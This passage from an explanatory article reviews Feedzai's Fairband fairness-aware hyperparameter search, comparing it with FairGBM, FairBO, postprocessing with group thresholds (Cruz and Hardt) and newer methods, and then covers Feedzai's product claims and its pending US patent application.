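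The fraud data are large enough to avoid this. In the preprint, FB-auto's fairness on these data was 69.7% in validation and 74.9% in the test. The improvements over fairness-blind search were also statistically significant on the fraud data, Adult and Donors Choose. But all 15 runs used the same validation and test sets, so the significance tests show that the results do not depend on a lucky search, but do not show whether they would hold for another bank or a later period.

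### Adding a bias-reducing algorithm to the search

Fairband can search through bias-reducing training methods as well as ordinary ones. To test this, the researchers added Exponentiated Gradient as a sixth option. This method trains a series of models, changing how heavily it penalizes different mistakes until the groups' error rates are close to equal. The final classifier picks one of these models at random for each decision. The researchers ran FB-auto 15 times with this option on both the fraud data and Adult.

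On Adult, Exponentiated Gradient reached combinations of fairness and precision that no other model reached, but FB-auto chose other model types more often. In the repository, Cruz and colleagues report that neural networks beat Exponentiated Gradient on Adult and that LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, beat it on the fraud data. They conclude that applying a bias-reducing method blindly can give a worse result than searching widely among ordinary models.

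The test supports that modest conclusion but does not show that selection is better than bias-reducing training. The researchers applied Exponentiated Gradient only to decision trees, and a single decision tree is usually a weaker model than LightGBM, which combines many trees. The comparison on the fraud data therefore mixes the effect of the fairness method with the effect of the underlying model. A better test would have applied Exponentiated Gradient to LightGBM as well.

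In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on ACSIncome, a modern counterpart of the Adult dataset. They measured fairness as equal opportunity between men and women, and selected models with an alpha of 0.75. Exponentiated Gradient scored 93.8% on fairness, compared with 74.6% for ordinary LightGBM, with about the same accuracy (81.6% and 81.1%). The Exponentiated Gradient models took more than 20 times as long to train.

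Saleiro and colleagues left Exponentiated Gradient out of their fraud experiment because it returns only a yes or no for each applicant. Without a risk score, a bank cannot adjust the threshold to catch as much fraud as possible within the 5% cap.

Their own method, FairGBM, adds fairness constraints to LightGBM's training and keeps the overall false positive rate within the cap. They compared it with ordinary LightGBM on account-opening data covering eight months, with applicants divided into those under 50 and those aged 50 or over. For each method they trained 100 random configurations, repeatedly drew 20 of the resulting models, and kept the one with the best combined score. The test results, with recall first, were:

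| Alpha | Ordinary LightGBM | FairGBM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 67.3% / 36.0% | 66.6% / 80.2% |
| 0.75 | 61.1% / 66.6% | 65.9% / 87.5% |
| 0.50 | 55.8% / 78.4% | 64.7% / 90.1% |

The middle column shows the effect of selection alone. Lowering alpha from 0.95 to 0.75 raises fairness by about 31 points and lowers recall by about 6 points, much as in the Fairband study. Training with constraints gives the bank a fairness score of 80.2%, with recall 0.7 points below that of the least fair LightGBM models, a difference that is not statistically significant. FairGBM took 2.4 times as long to train. The result suggests that much of Fairband's loss in performance comes from choosing among models that nobody trained to be fair. It also supports the researchers' advice to include bias-reducing methods in the search, if they suit the task.

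### The missing comparison with postprocessing

The Fairband experiments do not include postprocessing, although it is the most obvious alternative for a bank that already has a good model. The bank could take Hyperband's model, which catches 68.4% of fraud, and set a separate threshold for each age group so that both groups have a false positive rate of 5%. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in the FairGBM paper that such thresholds give a fairness score of 100% on the data used to set them. The score would be lower on new applications, but it might remain high with a dataset this large.

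The 2020 and 2021 experiments don't show how much recall the model would lose with separate thresholds. If the adjusted model still caught more than 64.0% of fraud, it could beat FB-auto on both measures without a new search, and Fairband's main advantage would be its single threshold for everyone. If the adjusted model caught much less, Fairband would also have an advantage in performance. Later researchers have compared the two approaches directly.

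## Later research and commercial use

### Parallel work at Amazon

Around the time that Cruz and colleagues developed Fairband, researchers at Amazon also found that hyperparameters alone can make a large difference to fairness. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained many random forests on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. Choosing a model with 67% accuracy instead of one with 69% cut their measure of unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04.

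Unlike Fairband, their search method, FairBO, starts from a limit on unfairness that the user sets. After a few random trials, it fits two statistical models, which predict how accurate and how unfair an untried configuration would be. It then tries the configuration with the highest value of:

expected improvement in accuracy × probability of meeting the fairness limit

Perrone and colleagues mention the Fairband preprint as parallel work and defend their use of a fixed limit. They argue that when a law or regulation already sets a limit, mapping the whole frontier wastes effort on models that the company could never use. In a test on the Adult dataset, FairBO found better permissible models than two frontier-mapping methods, neither of which was Fairband, with the same number of trials.

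Perrone and colleagues also found that the hyperparameters that affect fairness most are the ones that keep a model simple, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest. They suggest that a simpler model is less able to tell the groups apart. At the extreme, it gives everyone the same prediction, which makes it perfectly equal but useless for telling people apart. This may be one reason searches for fairer models usually lose some performance.

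In 2020, an overlapping team of Schmucker, Donini and colleagues published *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, which builds on Hyperband, as Fairband does. Their method gave each configuration 100 random pairs of weights for error and unfairness, and ranked it by its score under the most favourable pair. Random weights keep a wider variety of models in the search than Fairband's single alpha does, and the user gets a set of models to choose from. If a company later tightens its fairness requirement, it can pick another model without searching again. However, a configuration can survive by doing well on one measure alone, even if the model is useless.

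Both teams compared their searches with FERM, a method that builds a fairness constraint into training. The table shows the error rate of the most accurate model that each method found when the groups' rates of positive predictions could differ by at most ten percentage points:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FERM, linear model | 16.4% | 28.5% |
| FairBO, linear model | 17.5% | 30.7% |
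| FairBO, boosted trees | 16.0% | 31.3% |
| Hyperband with random weights, boosted trees | 15.9% | 31.0% |

With linear models, FERM did better than FairBO on both datasets. The searches beat FERM on Adult only when they used boosted trees, a stronger type of model, so their lead doesn't show that selection works better than fair training. Both teams also measured errors on the validation data that had guided the search. This can be misleading, as in Fairband's results on COMPAS, where fairness fell sharply between validation and test.

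### What a search cannot decide

Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, surveyed methods of this kind. They credit Cruz and colleagues with showing that a targeted search can improve fairness with a small loss in performance, and that different types of model offer different trade-offs between the two. They also cite Fairband as one method that fits easily into existing work, because it accepts ordinary models and any fairness measure.

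They still answer no to the question in their title. Somebody has to choose the fairness measure and the groups before a search can begin. Many measures conflict, and it is hard to foresee which groups a model will harm, especially where characteristics such as age and race combine. Earlier decisions also matter, including what the model is for. For example, changing the hyperparameters of a city's welfare fraud model won't help people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. The city could instead use machine learning to find those people.

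A model can also get a good fairness score by making more mistakes about the better-off group until false positive rates are equal, which usually doesn't help the worse-off group. The 5% cap in the fraud study rules out the crudest version of this, but a company that used Fairband without such a cap would have less protection.

Weerts and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output too readily. Data scientists may examine a model less closely if it comes from a search designed to be fair. This risk seems greater with FB-auto than with a search that presents several models, since FB-auto also sets the balance between fairness and performance.

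The survey by Weerts and colleagues supports Cruz and colleagues in the dispute over fixed limits. It considers the whole frontier more useful than a single model because people often revise their requirements once they see what is possible. Weerts and colleagues also doubt that legal rules translate neatly into numbers. The "80% rule", Perrone and colleagues' example of a legal limit, applies only in a narrow area of US labour law.

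Despite these objections, Weerts and colleagues want companies to have such tools. They argue that choosing a fairness measure is just as difficult without an automated search, and that an imperfect measure is often better than ignoring fairness. Automation could also give data scientists more time for questions that need human judgement, if their employers let them use it that way.

They decline to endorse any claim of progress in fairness that rests on the existing benchmark datasets, which they consider too far removed from real decisions. This criticism applies to Fairband's results on Adult and COMPAS, but much less to its results on real bank applications.

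### One accurate model with separate thresholds

The most serious challenge to Fairband comes from its first author, Cruz. After moving to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, he worked with Moritz Hardt, who had helped propose postprocessing in 2016. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether any method could beat the simple approach of training the most accurate model possible and then setting a separate threshold for each group. The 2020 Fairband preprint had described such corrections as inherently worse than learning a better model, and Perrone and colleagues had made the same claim.

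Cruz and Hardt used five datasets from a US census survey and one from a health survey, each with 49,000 to 2.3 million records. The census tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance coverage. Their fairness criterion was equalized odds, which requires the false positive rate and the true positive rate to be the same in every group. They measured a model's violation as the largest difference between any two groups in either rate. The main experiments compared four racial groups.

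For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 with each of 20 algorithms. Four of the algorithms were ordinary ones, such as gradient boosting and neural networks. The other 16 included a bias-reducing method, among them FairGBM and Exponentiated Gradient. Additional runs on just two racial groups brought the total to 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

The study chose every model's hyperparameters at random, partly to test approaches like Fairband indirectly. If careful selection could beat separate thresholds, some of these models should have done so. The study gave selection a better chance than a Fairband run would, because one run trains only ten configurations on all the data, while the pool for each task contained 200 fully trained ordinary models and 800 that used bias-reducing methods.

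Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier studies had put postprocessing at a disadvantage. The studies, they argued, had usually required exact equality from it but only approximate equality from other methods, and had often given the other methods a better underlying model. To make the fairness requirements comparable, Cruz and Hardt calculated the best thresholds for any permitted level of inequality. To account for differences in the underlying models, they introduced "unprocessing", resetting a model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy without regard to fairness.

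Suppose model A has an accuracy of 82% and a fairness violation of 0.30, while model B has 80% and 0.10. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A has the better underlying risk scores. Adjusting A's thresholds until its violation falls to 0.10 should then leave it at least as accurate as B.

The full procedure was:

1. Train the 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
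2. Unprocess every model on a validation set and keep the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Calculate group thresholds for that one model at each level of permitted violation, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on a separate test set.

In every scenario, the single adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within statistical error. In one of the paper's examples, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest average of accuracy and fairness, as Fairband does when alpha is 0.5. The most accurate model did at least as well once they adjusted its thresholds.

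The winning model on the census data always used gradient boosting, and on three of the five main tasks it came from a bias-reducing method. Cruz and Hardt note that these methods can use far more computation, which may help them learn better risk scores. A company that plans to set separate thresholds would pick its model for accuracy alone, but it may still want to try these methods for that reason.

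The finding is consistent with a theorem from Hardt's 2016 paper that postprocessing is a nearly optimal way to equalize error rates if a model's risk scores are nearly optimal. Woodworth and colleagues, whose work the Fairband preprint relied on, had constructed cases where postprocessing does poorly, but Cruz and Hardt saw no sign of such cases in their data.

### Whether a bank could use separate thresholds

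Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy and did not study fraud. Accuracy is of little use for detecting fraud when 99% of applications are legitimate, because a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate. A bank wants the highest recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

The logic should still hold. Suppose a bank knew the true probability that each application was fraudulent. It could flag the riskiest applications in each age group until it had flagged 5% of the legitimate ones in that group. No other method that gave both groups a 5% false positive rate would catch more fraud. Real models only approximate these probabilities, and the approximation may be worse with Feedzai's dataset, which has about 5,000 frauds, than with a census dataset of a million records. Only a direct test on fraud data would show how much this matters.

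The bank's task is easier in one respect, because equal false positive rates require only one fixed threshold per group. Exact equalized odds can require a model to make some decisions at random, which would be hard to justify to a customer.

The main obstacle to separate thresholds is that the bank must use each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Banks usually know an applicant's age, so in the fraud study the difficulty would be more legal than practical. Perrone and colleagues warn that using a sensitive attribute this way may invite legal challenges. Whether a bank can legally set thresholds by age depends on the country and the product. Fairband remains a reasonable option where separate thresholds are not allowed. Where they are, a bank should first try them on its existing model, since this requires no new training.

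### Newer search methods

More recent methods give users more fairness measures and more models to choose from. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (2024), Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues introduced ManyFairHPO, which optimizes performance and four fairness measures at once. Users see where the measures conflict before deciding how to weight them. On five public datasets, ManyFairHPO found trade-offs about as good as those from separate searches for each fairness measure. It also beat Exponentiated Gradient in most comparisons, although the researchers applied that method only to the most accurate configuration of each type of model.

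In their example of law school admissions, a model chosen for similar acceptance rates between racial groups accepted 13% of Black applicants, compared with 8% for a model chosen to treat equally qualified individuals alike. The first model also accepted more applicants who were likely to struggle, which could reinforce prejudice against the group it was meant to help. The researchers imagine the university and its diversity committee negotiating and agreeing to give weight to both kinds of fairness. Fairband optimizes one fairness measure at a time, so its users would have to check for conflicts between measures themselves.

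D'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, combined a hyperparameter search for random forests with a change to the training data. Their method switches the recorded group, such as male or female, for a random share of the people in the training set. On COMPAS, the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 17.0 for an ordinary random forest, and accuracy was about two points higher. On Adult, the same difference was 16.4 points instead of 19.1. Because FairRF changes both the data and the hyperparameters, these results do not show how much hyperparameter selection achieves by itself.

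D'Aloisio and colleagues' comparison with other methods gives Cruz and Hardt some support. Random forests with postprocessing offered the best trade-offs when fairness meant similar false positive and true positive rates.

Neither of these newer studies cites or tests Fairband. Cruz and Hardt tested the general idea of selection but did not run Fairband's algorithm. The evidence for the fraud results therefore still comes from the original team's experiments.

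### Fairband as a product

Feedzai announced Fairband on 17 March 2021 and promised it to customers in the second quarter of that year. The company advertised models that were up to 93% fairer on average, with "near-zero sacrifice" in accuracy and no additional training cost. The 93% matches the 2020 preprint's average fairness gain over four datasets, with a 7.3% loss of performance. On the fraud data, the dataset most like Feedzai's own business, the loss was 9%, which a bank would probably not consider near zero.

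The claim about training cost is more accurate, because Fairband uses the same budget as an ordinary hyperparameter search. But a bank that already has a satisfactory model would still have to pay for a new search.

When Feedzai announced Fairband, the product was not yet available to customers, but the FinTech Breakthrough awards programme had already named it "Fraud Prevention Innovation of the Year". In May, Feedzai (2021) reported two more honours: "RegTech of the Year" in the Asia FinTech Awards and a place among the software finalists in *Fast Company* magazine's World-Changing Ideas Awards. All three came within two months of the launch, too early to reflect much experience with the product.

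In June 2026, Feedzai's *Ethical AI Policy* still listed Fairband and FairGBM among the company's main contributions to responsible AI. Feedzai says in the policy that its product can measure bias and train less biased models, but doesn't say whether it uses Fairband for this. Neither the policy nor the two 2021 announcements include results from a bank that has used Fairband, such as how much fairer its models became or how much more fraud got through.

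### The patent application

Feedzai applied for a US patent in July 2021. The application, by Soares, Bizarro and colleagues including Cruz and Saleiro, was published in 2022 as *Bandit-Based Techniques for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*. Its central claim covers the idea behind FB-auto, which is to set the weight between fairness and performance according to the average fairness and performance of configurations that the search has already tried.

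After a final rejection of its patent application, Feedzai paid to continue the examination and submitted amended claims in December 2025. The examiner rejected these too, according to the latest response reproduced on Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent applications. The examiner did so partly because the claims describe an abstract idea, since a person could calculate the averages and choose a weight with pen and paper. The examiner also considered most of the claims obvious in light of two earlier papers on fair training.

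Feedzai had argued that the method is a technical solution to the technical problem of algorithmic bias. The examiner replied that Feedzai had not explained in the claims how the selected hyperparameters improve training, and suggested adding detail. The rejection was not final when Prosecution Insights last updated its page on 19 April 2026, so Feedzai could still amend the claims or contest the decision.
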